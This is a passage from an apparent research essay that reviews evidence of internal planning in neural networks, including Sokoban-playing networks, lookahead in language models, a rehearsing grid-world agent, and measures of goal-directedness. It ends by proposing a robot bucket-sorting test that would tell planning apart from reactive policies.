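*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by using standard difficult levels instead of specially built ones. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Edits to a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits that would have trapped a box tended to fail. This could mean that the network was still checking where the push would lead, though the edit covered only one square and may have conflicted with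 the rest of the plan.

The study also helps explain why waiting for six extra steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The network also sometimes walked in a circle on its own before touching a box. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that it had been using them to gain time.

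Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared the values of several complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the network's memory, each of which represents movement in one direction. The connections between these parts extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes for a box remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

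The connections contain part of a predictive model because they encode which square a move leads to. Clearing the 59 parts that store routes lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other parts lowered it by 10.5%. Cutting the connections through which routes suppress each other left both routes active.

This network comes close to planning in the sense that Bruce G's claim requires. It predicts where pushes will lead, links them to a target, and acts on the result, although nobody built a planner into it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes similar evidence from chess, where a study found that a network's internal activity contained information about the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns.

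However, Sokoban is much simpler than moving objects on a real table. The whole board is visible, every push has a predictable result, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board. The goal is always the same, so the network never has to work out from a sentence what the finished board should look like. The studies make it more plausible that a model-free robot policy could learn to plan, but they don't show that any existing one has.

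### Looking ahead in language models

Language models receive their goals in text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require evidence that a model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. They argue that predicting the later word with a probe, which researchers can often do, isn't enough to show planning, because a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is also easy to predict but doesn't plan.

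The simplest test uses "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" will follow. Qwen-3 14B, an openly available model, had internal features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made it much more likely in cases where models had got the article wrong. The effect on "a", the more common article, was almost zero.

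Smaller models sometimes had the necessary information but didn't use it. Given a problem in which four of five dogs leave, they could work out that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead than choosing an article, which depends only on the next word, because the whole second line should lead naturally to its last word. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom adjusted the earlier words in the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku did adjust the earlier words. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model prepared to end the next line with "rabbit", and changing this internal choice also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

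How far ahead a model looks also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models' internal activity mostly concerned the next few words when they continued sentences from an artificial grammar, but carried information about much later steps when they solved path-finding problems. This is a statistical association, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes such information from internal activity that demonstrably shapes the output. A language model that looks only one word ahead when it writes a sentence might still look further ahead when it directs a robot arm.

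A navigation study comes closer to the robot test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map made of text characters and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some maps, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs.

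Fetching the key first might reflect planning, or a model that has read about many games might pick up any key it sees. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still fetched the useless key in 17% of runs. A fixed habit would have produced a figure near 100%, so the model's choice usually depended on whether it needed the key, with some influence from habit. When two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. That result is less informative because collecting the key didn't make the route longer.

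Evidence from inside the model was weaker. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because routes on a map often include several moves in the same direction. Editing the activity of a single layer did not change the model's moves, but editing all layers at once did, so the researchers couldn't say which activity, if any, held a plan.

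### Rehearsing an unfamiliar task

The Obelisk Team (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, built a test in which imagining the outcome should be especially useful. Its agent lives in a small grid world with zombies that hurt it, "angels" that kill zombies, and a block that can break one door or kill one creature before it disappears. A separate network predicts what each action will do. The agent rehearses a task three times, then gets one real attempt.

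During training, the agent met zombies, angels and the single-use block in every pair, but the researchers never put all three together. In the test, several zombies roam outside a room full of angels. The best solution is to break the door and let the angels kill all the zombies, though it is tempting to use the block on the nearest one. Withholding the combination ensures that the agent hasn't practised this solution.

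During training, the researchers regularly generated new tasks, measured how much the agent's score rose between its first rehearsal and its final attempt, and kept the 10% of tasks with the largest gains. These tasks were hard to solve by reaction alone. As training continued, the agent scored lower on the withheld task before rehearsal and higher after it. Its final score stayed well below the maximum of 8, partly because its predictions were inaccurate. When it rehearsed in the real simulator instead, it chose the right door about 85% of the time.

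The team then changed the reward that the agent received in rehearsal when an angel killed a zombie. With the normal reward of 2, the agent opened the angels' door in 86% of real attempts. The figure fell to 61% with no reward and 25% with a penalty of 4. As with outcome devaluation in rats, this shows that an expected result influenced the choice. Planning could also explain some of the door openings with no reward, because dead zombies can no longer hurt the agent.

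Although the engineers gave this agent its predictive model, their method of choosing tasks could help with Bruce G's test. Researchers could run a system with a known planner on candidate variants, both with the planner on and with it off, and keep the variants where the planner makes the most difference.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by asking how well the goal predicts the system's choices, compared with random guessing. For each decision, the score is

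ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(probability under random choice)

averaged over what the system does. The prediction allows for imperfect skill, at whatever level fits the behaviour best. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. An easy goal gives a lower score, because many policies would reach it and success is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

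A high score is mainly evidence that a system isn't choosing at random. If only one of ten commands is right at each step of the sorting task, any system that always chooses it will get the maximum score of 72 × ln 10, or about 166, whether it is a planner, a feedback controller or a lookup table. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that studying a system's internal mechanisms could have advantages over a purely behavioural measure.

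Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something different, namely how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They first test it on separate parts of a task, then calculate how well it should do on the whole. Its goal-directedness is

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one text-based task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose towers built from randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow an average of 17.4 cm, and its actual towers average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill should allow, which is 1.6 / 2.4, or about 0.67.

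Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. A system can therefore fail a long robot task because it doesn't use an ability it has. Testing the parts of the task separately would help researchers recognize such cases, but a high score on this measure doesn't show that a system plans.

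*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. Even if that is right, researchers can compare two specific explanations of a robot's behaviour, as long as the explanations predict different moves.

### Three changes to the bucket task

Suppose a table has three buckets, a red cube and a blue cube. A wide yellow block lies across the mouth of bucket 1, and the only other places it fits are across the mouth of bucket 2 or bucket 3. The instruction is to put the red cube in bucket 1 and then the blue cube in bucket 2. As before, moving one object takes six commands.

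A system that plans moves the yellow block first and puts it on bucket 3, because bucket 2 must stay open. It finishes in eighteen commands. A simple reactive policy picks up the red cube, carries it to bucket 1, and only then responds to the block. A better-trained reactive policy clears bucket 1 first but does not favour bucket 3 over bucket 2. If it covers bucket 2, it has to move the block again, which takes six more commands. Both reactive policies may succeed eventually, so researchers should record where the block goes first, or stop the run after about twenty commands.

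In half of the runs, the instruction could send the blue cube to bucket 3 instead, so that the yellow block belongs on bucket 2. The first picture is the same in both cases, and only the later part of the text determines where the block belongs. A policy that always chose the same bucket would be right in five runs out of ten. One that chose at random would get all ten right about 0.1% of the time. A planner that chose correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right about 35% of the time, so ten correct choices would be more than 300 times as likely from this planner as from random choice.

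A system could still pass by following one reactive rule, which is never to cover a bucket that the instruction mentions. To rule this out, the researchers could add a green cube that belongs in bucket 3 and is already there. The instruction would then mention all three buckets, but a planner would cover bucket 3 because it needs nothing more. The researchers should also include runs in which the yellow block lies on a bucket that the task doesn't require. A planner would leave the block there, while a system that habitually clears buckets would move it, much as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched the useless key.

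The second change alters the goal halfway through the task. Suppose the red cube is in bucket 1 and the claw is holding the blue cube when a new instruction sends the blue cube to bucket 3, which is open. A planner would take it to bucket 3, but so would a reactive policy that rereads the instruction before each move. Many VLAs have failed simpler tests of this kind by continuing with a practised task, so success would show that the text affects the robot's behaviour, but not that the system plans.

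A better new instruction would ask for both cubes in bucket 1, with the blue one at the bottom. A planner puts the blue cube down, takes the red cube out, and then puts the blue cube in, followed by the red one. A reactive policy that moves the blue cube toward its destination drops it on top of the red one and then has to take both out. The first few commands after the new instruction would show the difference, even if both systems finished the task.

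The third change is to require the system to give every command before the arm starts. A policy that responds only to the current picture would keep choosing the same command, because the picture never changes. If it also receives its earlier commands as input, it may repeat the routine it practised for moving a cube. This could be enough to sort cubes on an uncluttered table, but with the yellow block in place, the routine would leave the red cube on top of the block. A planner would list the commands for moving the block before those for moving the cube. With commands such as "Move forward 6 inches", it would also have to predict where the claw will be after each one.

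Failure is also more informative on the short task, because a perfect list of eighteen commands would succeed in about 83% of runs if each command works 99% of the time. Each run should use a new layout so that the system can't learn one sequence by practice, as the models may have done in the hallway trials. The people in the comparison should also have to type their whole list before the arm moves.
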